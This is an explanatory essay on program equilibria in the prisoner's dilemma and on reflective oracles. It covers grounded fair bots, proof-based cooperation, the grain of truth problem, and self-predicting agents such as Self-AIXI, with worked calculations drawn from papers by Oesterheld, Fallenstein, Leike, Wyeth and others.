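In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other program and then acts for her. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Suppose both submit this program:

```
maximise(opponent):
    for each a in [cooperate, defect]:
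        score(a) = payoff of a against opponent(maximise)
    return the action with the highest score
```

Here, "opponent(maximise)" means running the opponent's program with "maximise" as its input. The calls go as follows:

1. Program 1 starts to score "cooperate" and runs program 2 to see what it does.
2. Program 2 starts to score "cooperate" and runs a copy of program 1.
3. That copy starts to score "cooperate" and runs a copy of program 2.
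4. The copy of program 2 runs another copy of program 1, and so on.

The list has only two actions, but no copy ever finishes scoring the first.

A program that runs its opponent and copies the result has the same problem. If two such programs meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent outcomes, just as every number is a fixed point of f(x) = x. The programs reach neither outcome because each keeps simulating the other and never halts.

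A program can avoid simulating its opponent by comparing the opponent's text with its own, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and neither can gain by switching. But a single extra space in one text makes both programs defect, so the players have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

### Stopping at random

In *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), the remedy is to keep the simulation but give it a small chance of stopping at every level. The resulting program is a grounded fair bot:

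```
fair_bot(opponent):
    with probability ε, return cooperate
    otherwise, return opponent(fair_bot)
```

When two fair bots meet, each may simulate the other, and that simulated copy may run a simulation in turn. Every copy has the same chance ε of stopping, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last copy cooperates, the copy that ran it does the same, and so on back to the start, so both programs always cooperate. A chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 19 if ε is 0.05. With that ε, about 0.6% of chains contain 100 or more.

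The random stop also determines which of the consistent answers the programs reach. Let x and y be their probabilities of cooperating. Without the stop, the only requirement is that x = y. With it, the probabilities have to satisfy

x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x,

and the only solution is x = y = 1. Each level of simulation multiplies any difference by 1 − ε, so the function is a contraction with one fixed point. If the programs defected when they stopped, the only solution would be for both to defect.

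A player facing a fair bot might still do better with some other program. Suppose hers cooperates with probability c. The fair bot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. She takes $1 with probability 1 − c and receives $3 whenever the fair bot cooperates, so on average she gets

(1 − c) + 3(ε + (1 − ε)c) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

This rises with c if ε is below 2/3, and at exactly 2/3 she has nothing to gain by defecting. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit for these payoffs. With ε = 0.05, a program that always defects against the fair bot gets $1.15 on average, and one that always cooperates gets $3. The fair bot averages $0.95 against the defector, slightly less than the $1 it would get by defecting.

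As in Newcomb's problem, the probability c affects the payoff both directly and through the fair bot, which predicts the player's program by running it. A player who picks a program to submit therefore maximises a diagonal payoff. If she could instead choose an act while the fair bot's act stayed fixed, she would defect.

Oesterheld tells Filan that asking which program a person should submit is less philosophical than asking what a program should do when others are simulating it. The programs in these equilibria don't have to maximise anything. The fair bot, for example, cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn it $4. Filan also finds the method wasteful, because a smaller ε only makes two fair bots simulate each other for longer before they cooperate, and Oesterheld largely agrees.

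### More than two players

The fair bot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The fair bot's random stopping corresponds to the first round. Oesterheld turns other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way, as long as they respond only to the opponent's last move. The programs inherit properties of the strategies, such as how much an opponent can outscore them.

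With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call the result a "hydra of simulations" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If a program skips each simulation independently with probability ε = 0.05, every run starts 1.9 new runs on average. The tenth level then has more than 600 runs on average, and the chance that the process ever ends is about 0.3%.

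A program could avoid this by simulating one opponent chosen at random, but it might then punish the wrong player. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 can punish either player 2 or player 3 for defecting. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and the result is a defection, that result doesn't show whether player 2 defected first or was responding to a defection by player 3.

Programs that simulate one another can avoid doing so endlessly if they all receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below a threshold ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anyone. If the count is three, for example, it runs all the programs on shortened sequences, in which they count two, one and zero. The count falls at every level, so the simulations must end. The programs can also respond to a whole history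 of simulated moves instead of only the last one.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, with this shared randomness, programs of this kind can sustain almost any outcome the players could achieve together, provided each player gets more than the others could hold her to by punishing her. This allows cooperation but also outcomes barely better than punishment, and Oesterheld tells Filan that he has "very mixed feelings" about such results.

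Without shared randomness, punishment is harder to coordinate. Suppose Alice defects rarely and at random, and two other players simulate her with different random numbers. One may see her defect and try to punish her while the other sees her cooperate and does not. If punishment requires both of them, she can often avoid it. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs can't sustain all the outcomes that they can with shared randomness, and leave open which ones remain possible.

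### Proof instead of simulation

A program can also search for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and cooperate if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other by Löb's theorem, because a proof that they both cooperate would lead them both to cooperate. No program can decide in general whether a proof exists, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the method still works if the programs consider only proofs up to some sufficient length. Oesterheld proves that these programs also cooperate with grounded fair bots if ε is at most 2/3, so two players don't have to agree on a method in advance. Simulation is more practical when the opponent is a large neural network, which is easy to run but hard to prove anything about.

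### An oracle that can answer at random

Fair bots and proof-searching programs have a built-in rule for cooperating. An agent that maximises its payoff in any game needs to know how likely its opponent is to take each action. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives such agents a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs. A halting oracle would not be enough, because it can predict ordinary programs but cannot always predict programs that use the same oracle.

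A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program M return 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if M's probability of returning 1 is above p, and no if it is below p. If the two are equal, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities. Answering some questions at random lets the oracle handle a program that queries it about the program's own output and then returns the opposite, which would contradict any fixed answer.

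This program tries to do the opposite of its prediction:

```
contrary():
    ask whether contrary() returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2
    return 0 if the answer is yes, or 1 if it is no
```

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If x is above 1/2, the program returns 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, so x would have to be 0.
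- If x is below 1/2, the program returns 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, so x would have to be 1.
- If x is exactly 1/2, the program returns 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may then answer at random, so this value is consistent.

The same reasoning made a fair coin the only self-consistent policy in Death in Damascus. By querying the oracle with different values of p, a program can find its own probability to any precision. But it can't establish that the probability is exactly 1/2, because it could then contradict the oracle.

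### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle's answers have to be consistent for all programs at once, including programs that query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

Imagine an infinite list that gives, for every question, the probability that the oracle answers yes, and for every program, the probability that it returns 1. A second list fits the first if it meets two conditions:

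- For each question, the second list has the oracle answer yes if the first list puts the program's probability above p, and no if it puts it below. If the two are equal, any probability of answering yes is allowed.
- For each program, the second list gives the probability that follows from the program's next step. If that step is a fair coin toss, this is the average of the first list's probabilities for the two ways the program could continue. If the step is a question to the oracle, the average is weighted by the first list's probability of each answer.

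A list that fits itself describes a reflective oracle. The theorem guarantees that such a list exists, because the lists that fit any given list form a convex set, and these sets vary without sudden gaps. This requires that the oracle be allowed to answer at random when the probabilities are equal. If it had to give a definite answer there, its answers would jump from no to yes, and no list could fit itself at the entry for "contrary".

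### Maximising with one question

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can now maximise by asking a single question. Let U(0) and U(1) be its average payoffs from the two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program E that would return 1 with probability

(U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2.

The probability that E returns 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2. The agent takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. With more than two actions, it can compare them two at a time.

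In the prisoner's dilemma, with cooperating as action 1 and the payoffs divided by 4, defecting is better by 0.25 whatever the opponent does. E therefore returns 1 with probability (−0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent defects. E contains the opponent's program, and the opponent's question refers back to the agent, but the calls can't go on forever because each agent asks one question and stops.

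Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents that predict one another using a shared reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each side half the time, and the oracle's random answers make them do so. If a game has several equilibria, each one corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the oracle the agents share determines which equilibrium they play.

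The oracle ends the infinite regress, but two copies of this agent still defect and get $1 each, while two fair bots get $3 each. The agent holds its opponent's program fixed when it compares its actions, as causal decision theory recommends. Its choice is self-consistent but doesn't maximise the diagonal payoff.

### What can be computed

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could estimate the probability that the oracle answers yes, with an error of at most a third. "Contrary" could run this program instead of asking the oracle, and return 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. "Contrary" would then always return the same number, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it. The estimate would be accurate enough to identify that answer, and "Contrary" would return the opposite, which would make the oracle wrong.

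Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) show in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's answers, but nobody can tell how close the estimates are at any point. They build the oracle by searching in stages. Stage k covers the first k questions, rounds each probability to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ and runs each program for at most k steps, so a computer can check its consistency in finite time. If no consistent extension exists, the search backtracks to try another branch. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search eventually stops revising any given stage.

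For a suitable finite set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues construct an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria supply the oracle's answers, so any algorithm for finding equilibria can compute those answers. But finding equilibria can take exponentially long, so even for these questions the oracle doesn't make the calculation easier.

### The grain of truth problem

The agents discussed so far know one another's programs, but more often a player has to learn how the others behave by watching them. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who assign probabilities to their opponents' strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and choose the best response. In 1993, they proved that such players come close to a Nash equilibrium of a known, infinitely repeated game if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". In the simplest form of this condition, each player gives positive probability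 to the strategies the others actually use.

The condition is hard to meet because the other players are also choosing best responses to their beliefs. Meeting it requires a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike and colleagues give a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a class in which each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about such an opponent is another strategy in the class. Adding tit for tat to the class makes this false. The class of all computable strategies has a different problem, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is predicting.

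Leike and colleagues solve the problem by using the class of all programs that can consult one particular reflective oracle, which includes every computable strategy. An agent in the class can use the oracle to predict any other member, average these predictions according to its beliefs and find a best response. The resulting strategy also belongs to the class because it is a program that consults the oracle. Agents can therefore predict others as powerful as themselves.

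An agent that also has to learn the rules of the game can still play badly. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. The agent that wins when the coins match repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and its opponent always plays heads. Either agent could win every round by changing its strategy while the other kept to its own. But each is almost certain that changing would lead to a reward of zero forever, so neither tries it or discovers its mistake.

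Thompson sampling solves this problem by making the agents explore. An agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, then draws again. If all the agents do this, the probability that each one's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1. Leike and colleagues prove this for every computable game, using strategies that are themselves limit-computable.

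*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), a later revision involving two of the same researchers, acknowledges that the earlier work had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies one. It also explains why this solution doesn't conflict with a 2001 impossibility result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. In that result, the payoffs in matching pennies change by small random amounts, so rational players are almost never exactly indifferent between actions and don't randomise. They then either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit the other's predictable play. In the new setting, the payoffs can't change by arbitrary amounts, and the oracle affects the agents' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

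### Agents that also predict themselves

Wyeth and colleagues apply the reflective oracle to Self-AIXI, an agent that maximises only over its next action and predicts its later actions, rather than planning them, as if they were part of its environment. Its beliefs are consistent only if its actual policy is among those it thinks it might follow. Earlier work assumed this, and the oracle provides a class of policies for which it is true.

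Wyeth and colleagues note that the agent reasons like an evidential decision theorist if the formula updates its beliefs on the action it is considering. If the formula leaves out that update, the agent becomes a kind of causal decision theorist that looks one step ahead.

Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles for their self-predicting agents, in a framework they call embedded universal predictive intelligence. The agents' hypotheses can then include other agents of the same kind, so each can predict others that are predicting it, without an endless chain of simulations.

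The agents' evidential reasoning affects their choice when one of them plays the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Suppose the agent assigns probability s to the copy choosing the same action as it does. Cooperating is worth 3s on average, and defecting is worth s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 3s, so cooperating is better if s is above 2/3. An agent that is certain of the match cooperates and gets $3, the highest payoff available when both choose the same action. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues also have a reflective oracle, but they defect because they treat the copy's action as fixed. A solution to the problem of mutual prediction therefore works with either decision rule.

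Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given how similar the agents really are. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each policy only has to be best according to that agent's own beliefs, including those about similarity. The agents provably converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, where they can still hold mistaken beliefs about actions they never take.

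These multi-agent results all assume that every agent consults the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues consider this assumption critical but hard to justify for people. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend for an agent that predicts itself, since it can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment.
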